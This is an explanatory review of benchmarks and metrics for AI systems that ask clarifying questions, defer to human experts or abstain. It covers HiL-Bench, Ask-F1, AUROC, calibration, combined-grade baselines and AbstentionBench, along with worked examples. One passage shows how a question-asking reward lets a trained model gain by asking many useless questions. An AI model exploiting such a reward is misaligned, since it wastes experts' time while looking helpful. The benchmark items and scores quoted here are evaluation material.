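In longer tasks, a model may not discover what it lacks until it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Trained annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these gaps, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One database task, for example, was to find the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick".

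Most of the gaps are hard to notice from the instructions alone. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it saw just the task description. The annotators chose gaps that a model couldn't fill by guessing or searching, so the model had to ask.

A simulated human answered the questions. Llama-3.3-70B compared each question with the task's list of gaps. If the question targeted a gap, the system returned the stored answer. Otherwise, it returned only "irrelevant question". According to human labels, 97% of the questions Llama accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of all relevant questions.

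Trinh and colleagues score the questions with Ask-F1, which combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A model therefore can't easily score well by asking about everything.

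The next table shows how often each model completed a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

| Model and tasks | Full information | Had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% |
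| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The models were capable of most of the tasks but did not ask for what they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6, but nearly two thirds were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks but still fell short on most of the tasks, because a model has to fill every gap to succeed. With an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in only 14% of attempts.

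Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed these scores, which are probably the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT 6.1 Terra | 68.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
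| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 35.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 24% of all tasks in the original study, so the leaderboard isn't directly comparable with the earlier results. On the leaderboard, the best models complete twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6. Newer models aren't always better at asking, since Mistral Large 4, a recent release, scores slightly below Opus 4.6.

Some of the remaining failures probably still happen because the models don't ask for missing information. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* showed in October 2026 that the leading models completed about 99% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which have no deliberately hidden gaps. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so this result only roughly indicates how well the models could do on HiL-Bench with full information.

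The simulated human answers every relevant question correctly, exactly and immediately, and keeps replying however many irrelevant questions it gets. A real doctor might give a vague answer or not know. Ask-F1 also doesn't account for how long a question takes to answer, so asking for a number from the record counts the same as asking for an opinion that takes the doctor ten minutes.

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, they added a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. With 120 training tasks in each domain, its precision, recall and task completion rate all improved on 30 new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned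 something general about recognising missing information, although 30 tasks are a small test.

That reward encourages the model to ask questions even when they probably won't help. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses only 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above 0.1 ÷ (0.55 + 0.1), or about 15%. A simulated human can handle that many useless questions, but a busy doctor probably couldn't. Raising the penalty to 0.55 would make the model ask only when a question is more likely than not to be useful.

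## Measuring whether a deferral system works

A deferral system should give users better answers for a reasonable amount of expert time. Many published measures cover only the model's part, such as how well its confidence signal separates good drafts from bad ones, and these measures can improve while users get worse answers.

### Measuring the confidence signal

Suppose a model writes five drafts:

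| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

AUROC compares the confidence of every right draft with that of every wrong one. In five of the six pairs here, the right draft has the higher confidence, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. AUROC depends only on how the drafts rank by confidence, so halving every confidence level would leave it at 0.83, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would then defer all five drafts. For graded answers, one can count how often the better answer has the higher confidence among all pairs with different grades.

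The risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. If the system returns the one, two, three, four or five most confident drafts, the error rates are 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%. The area under the curve is the average of these rates, 0.20. A perfect ordering would give 0.13, and a random one would average 0.40, the error rate over all the drafts. The area depends on the quality of the drafts as well as on the signal, so a fair comparison of signals uses the same drafts. A better model that is wrong only 10% of the time has an area of about 0.10 even with a random signal, which is lower than the 0.13 this model could reach with a perfect one.

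The error rate in the example rises from 25% to 33% when the threshold goes from 0.6 to 0.7, because the stricter threshold removes a correct draft. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* when raising the threshold can't increase the error rate. For any two thresholds, the answers with confidence scores between them must be no more accurate on average than the answers above the higher one. Doku tested this on recommendations, online shopping and hospital triage, not on language models. On film ratings split by date, a confidence signal based on the number of past ratings violated the condition as often as a random signal did.

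To compute the calibration error, one sorts the drafts into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. With one group for 0.8 and above and another for the rest, the example gives

0.4 × |1.00 − 0.85| + 0.6 × |0.33 − 0.57| = 0.20.

If the model instead gave every draft a confidence of 0.6, the calibration error would be zero, because 60% of the drafts are right. But the AUROC would fall to 0.5, and no threshold could separate the right drafts from the wrong ones.

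Methods with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. *OmniMed-Jev* compared two ways of getting decisions from one medical image model and found similar accuracy, but in three of four kinds of task, one had 9 to 126 times less reliability error, a measure of miscalibration. An average over all questions can also hide errors that cancel out, such as when a model is 15 points overconfident on heart questions and 15 points underconfident on skin questions. It therefore helps to break results down, as *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) did by evaluating uncertainty measures across eleven clinical specialties and six types of question.

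### The combined grade on 100 questions

Suppose a model and a doctor both answer the same 100 questions. The model averages 0.70 and the doctor 0.80. The system defers 20 questions, on which the model averages 0.30 and the doctor 0.60. On the other 80, the model averages (70 − 6) ÷ 80 = 0.80. The combined grade is the average over the answers that users receive:

(80 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.60) ÷ 100 = 0.76.

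Deferring 20 questions at random would give a combined grade of 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.72, so choosing which questions to defer adds 0.04. Assuming that the doctor scored the usual 0.80 on the deferred questions would raise the calculated grade to 0.80 and double the apparent benefit of choosing.

To find the best possible choice, we need to know how both sides do on each kind of question. Suppose the 100 questions divide as follows, and the system defers the vague ones:

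| Questions | Number | Model | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too vague to answer well | 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Answer depends on the patient's record | 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary | 60 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The doctor gains 0.30 per vague question and 0.45 per question that needs the record. If the system can defer only 20 questions, it should defer the ones that need the record.

The next table also shows the total loss per question, which is 1 minus the combined grade, plus a penalty of 0.05 for each deferred question. An operator could also add a penalty for harmful answers.

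| Policy | Combined grade | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 20 deferred at random | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 20 vague questions deferred | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 20 record questions deferred | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Both groups deferred | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Doctor alone | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The system that defers the vague questions beats both the model alone and random deferral, but its total loss is the same as when the doctor answers everything. A test without the doctor-alone baseline would not show this. If each handover carried a penalty of 0.10, the total loss would be 0.26 for the system and 0.30 for the doctor alone.

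Plotting the combined grade against the share of drafts deferred gives a curve. In this example, deferring the model's worst drafts first raises the grade from 0.70 to 0.76, and then to 0.85 at 40% deferred. Deferring more lowers the grade to 0.80, because the doctor does worse than the model on ordinary questions. Some studies report an average over the whole curve, which includes levels of deferral that a clinic could never staff.

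Suppose an operator switches from deferring the record questions to deferring the vague ones. The average grade of the answers the model returns rises from 0.75 to 0.80, so the selective risk improves. The AUROC can improve too. If drafts graded below 0.40 count as poor and each group's drafts are alike, a signal that ranks the vague questions lowest has an AUROC of 1, while one that ranks the record questions lowest and the vague ones next has an AUROC of 0.75. Yet the combined grade falls from 0.79 to 0.76. Calibration could also improve while the combined grade falls because, like the other two measures, it doesn't depend on the doctor.

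The combined grade can improve while the total cost rises, if the system defers many questions for small improvements. The total cost accounts for both the grade and the deferrals, but it depends on the penalties the operator chose, so a report should also give the grade and the share of questions deferred.

Ordinary logs can't supply these baselines because they record only the answer the system sent. The operator needs a sample of questions that both the model and the doctor have answered.

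### Baselines in a published test

*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) includes all the baselines a fair test needs, though the expert was a larger language model and the task was classification. BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text, classified sentences by whether they described a harmful effect of a drug, and could defer to GPT-5-nano. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on 500 sentences.

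| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| BioBERT alone | 0.911 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 |
| Random deferral of 7% | 0.903 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.921 |
| Learned rule, 7% deferred | 0.928 |

Random deferral made the system worse because GPT-5-nano is the weaker of the two models on this task. The learned rule's gain must therefore come from choosing the right sentences to defer. But its advantage over a plain threshold is only 0.007, and Kondadadi and Ortega caution that differences below 0.01 may not be statistically significant. They also compared the system with an oracle, which picks the correct model whenever the two disagree. The gap between a system and the oracle is how much a better rule could still gain.

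### Who stands in for the human

Few tests have people answer the deferred questions. The simplest substitute is the reference answer, which makes the expert perfect. Others simulate an expert who is right a fixed share of the time. In the example with 100 questions, both choices reverse the result:

| Assumed grade of the doctor | Vague questions deferred | Record questions deferred |
|---|---|---|
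| Always 1 (perfect labels) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Always 0.80 (fixed error rate) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Actual grades | 0.76 | 0.79 |

If the simulated expert is equally good on every question, the system that removes the model's worst drafts scores best, whether or not a real person could improve them. Such tests can show whether a signal finds poor drafts and whether an algorithm handles a queue, as in the experiments of Saketos and colleagues. They can't show whether the system sends people the right questions. Simulations in which expert quality varies, such as those of Mou and colleagues, where experts tire, can show whether a rule adapts, but only to a pattern the researchers chose.

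A larger model makes real mistakes on real text, so researchers can use it to test whether a rule identifies what another answerer is good at. But it can't open a patient's record, get tired or react to a handover, and it may make the same mistakes as the smaller model or the labels. In a second test, Kondadadi and Ortega labelled treatment outcomes in hospital notes with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 and kept only the 83.8% of cases on which the two models agreed. A domain expert agreed with all 139 labels in a sample. GPT-5-nano again stood in for the human expert. Its F1 score of 0.967 may be higher than it would be on all the notes, because dropping the disputed cases probably removed many that are hard for a language model.

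Recorded human answers contain people's actual mistakes on the same questions. Researchers can reuse these answers to test any number of deferral rules and compute the whole combined-grade curve. The Rwandan and Kenyan clinicians' answers could serve this purpose, since experts graded them beside the models' answers. But the clinicians answered without knowing that a model had declined the question, and usually without a queue of similar hard cases to work through.

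Only studies with live participants can show how people respond to the handover itself. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more needed treatments after seeing a message that the model was deferring. But live studies are expensive and usually test one rule on a few cases. A hospital could do better by randomly assigning incoming questions to two deferral rules and grading the answers that patients receive. This would capture the effects of delay, fatigue and unanswered questions, but it would not show what the doctor would have written for the questions that the model kept.

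### Abstention on medical questions

Many benchmarks measure only whether a model declines to answer. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents one called MedQAbstain. The researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and added "I abstain", which they described as a safety-critical choice with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question.

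Lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) listed accuracies above 96% for its three best models on a standard set of medical exam questions, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), another test with the correct option removed, separates the two abilities more directly and also measures whether success on the original questions carries over to rejecting the options once the right one is missing.

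*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that newer models differ widely in how often they still answer a question after the correct answer has been removed. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often on every benchmark, but it still answered 17% of these questions about long texts (QuALITY), 38% on graduate-level science (GPQA) and 54% on medicine with images (MedXpertQA-MM). The Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of them on every benchmark.

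A test of abstention must include answerable questions, because a model that always abstained would get a perfect score if no option were ever right. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark in Arctic science, therefore separates appropriate abstentions from false ones. Its "abstention recall" also penalises wrong answers to answerable questions, so its figures cannot be compared with figures from benchmarks that count only unanswerable questions.

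Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, came closer to clinical conditions by having GPT-4.1-mini remove key details from multiple-choice medical questions, much as patients leave details out of messages. Adding an option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty more than removing the details did. Human annotators reviewed a subset of the questions and judged abstaining medically appropriate in 77.6% of cases. Of the model's abstentions, 71.4% were appropriate (its precision), but it abstained in only 13.2% of the cases where it should have (its recall).

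If a model abstained on randomly chosen questions from this subset, about 77.6% of its abstentions would be appropriate, slightly more than the 71.4% the tested model achieved. This casts doubt on Machcha and colleagues' conclusion that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But the percentages fit very small counts. Abstention was probably needed in 38 of 49 cases, and the model probably abstained 7 times, 5 of them appropriately. The 95% range for precision is therefore wide, from 29% to 96%. The low recall, probably 5 of the 38 needed abstentions, is better established, with a range of about 4% to 28%.

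The wording of the refusal may matter for deferral. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on three medical datasets and worded the refusal as "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". The last is the closest to deferral, although models that asked for assistance received none. Step-by-step reasoning improved abstention in most of the 17 models, but Machcha and colleagues found that it had little effect and that the Qwen models' thinking mode slightly reduced abstention.

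### Abstention on general questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested free-text replies to questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Other questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. A reply could count as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or answered only part of the question. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

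The models date from 2025 or earlier. Their recall ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built on, often after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, later found that this tendency is easy to change. They tested Qwen3 reasoning models on 744 questions, some of them from AbstentionBench. Before further training, Qwen3-8B handled 47.8% of the unanswerable questions correctly, and 78.7% when given a two-sentence instruction to abstain on such questions. They then used a single problem, about a payphone call with no initial rate, to train the model to respond without the instruction as it would with it. After ten updates, it handled 85.9%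 of the unanswerable questions correctly, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 92.1% to 89.1%.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters to abstain and compared one with three commercial models. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists figures for this comparison in *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* and *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*. FreshQA contains questions whose answers change over time, and UMWP contains mathematics problems, some of which can't be solved.

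| Model | FreshQA: recall | FreshQA: accuracy | UMWP: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 63.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.7% | 70.5% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 19.6% | 81.8% | 62.3% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 71.4% | 52.3% | 56.6% |

Gemini 3 seems to do worst at recognising outdated knowledge, but the benchmark may be outdated. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, an independent implementation, notes that the original FreshQA comparison used question lists from October and December 2024. A question counted as unanswerable if its answer had changed between the two. A model with later training data may know the new answer and be right to give it. If Pan and colleagues used the same lists, some of Gemini 3's supposed failures could be correct answers.

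A high abstention rate can also come from the prompt's wording alone. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

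### What a refusal leaves out

All these benchmarks end the evaluation when the model declines. AbstentionBench gives a model the same credit for declining the question about the dog as for declining a question whose answer nobody knows. A vet can weigh the dog and work out the dose, but an expert sent the other question can only say that nobody knows, which the model could have told the user itself.

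Suppose 100 unanswerable questions include 50 that a person with the right record could answer and 50 that nobody could. A model that declines only the first 50 has the same recall, 50%, as a model that declines only the other 50. But deferring the first 50 would get users answers they need, while deferring the other 50 would take up expert time and produce no answers. To tell these systems apart, researchers would have to send the declined questions to people, grade the replies, record the time spent and count the questions that got no reply.

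Removing the correct option from a multiple-choice question creates a similar problem. The missing answer is still known, and a doctor or a model could write it if they didn't have to choose from the list. Failing to reject a faulty list is a real weakness, but it is little evidence of whether the model would send a patient a bad free-text answer.

### Error bars when the grades are uncertain

Many of these comparisons rest on few questions. The FreshQA recalls are consistent with a set of 56 unanswerable questions, so the 95% margin on GPT-5.2's figure would be about 13 percentage points either way. On a set of controversial questions, Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench KUQ Cont* lists recalls of 100%, 92.9% and 85.7% for the three commercial models, which are consistent with abstaining on 14, 13 and 12 of 14 questions. Repeating a test can also change the result. When Inspect Evals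 ran Llama 3.1 8B on at most 100 questions per dataset, the model's recall on mathematics exam questions was 51%, compared with 65% in the original study. If about half the sampled questions were unanswerable, chance could explain this difference.

A deferral system's gain over the model alone comes entirely from the deferred questions. In the example with 100 questions, the gain was 0.06. If the differences between the doctor's and the model's grades on the 20 deferred questions have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% margin of error for the gain is about 0.04, so the true gain could be from 0.02 to 0.10.

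That margin covers the choice of questions and random noise in individual grades. It doesn't cover a grader who is consistently too harsh on either the model or the doctor. If a judge marks the doctor's replies down by 0.10, the doctor's true average on the deferred questions is 0.70, and the true combined grade is 0.78 instead of 0.76.

To include the uncertainty in the grades, an operator can resample them along with the questions:

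1. Draw 100 questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep each question's two answers and deferral decision together.
2. Draw a set of raters in the same way, and average their grades for each answer. If several doctors wrote the replies, resample the doctors too.
3. If a model did the grading, also redraw the sample that people checked, and recalculate the correction for the judge's errors.
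4. Compute the difference in combined grade between the system and each baseline.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the error bar.

With only one rater, step 2 can't show how much the result depends on that person, so the operator needs at least one more rater for part of the sample. If the raters include both doctors and patients, the operator should compute separate results for each group. Moon resampled only questions for the error bars but repeated the analysis with a second grader, a text-matching program. Switching graders changed the conclusions of two of the seven planned tests.

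Noisy grades also make the best possible choice look better than it is. Suppose the model and the doctor are equally good on every question, but each grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. Picking whichever answer got the higher grade would appear to gain about 0.06 per question, although the true gain is zero. Using one rater's grades to choose the answer and another's to score it can avoid this.
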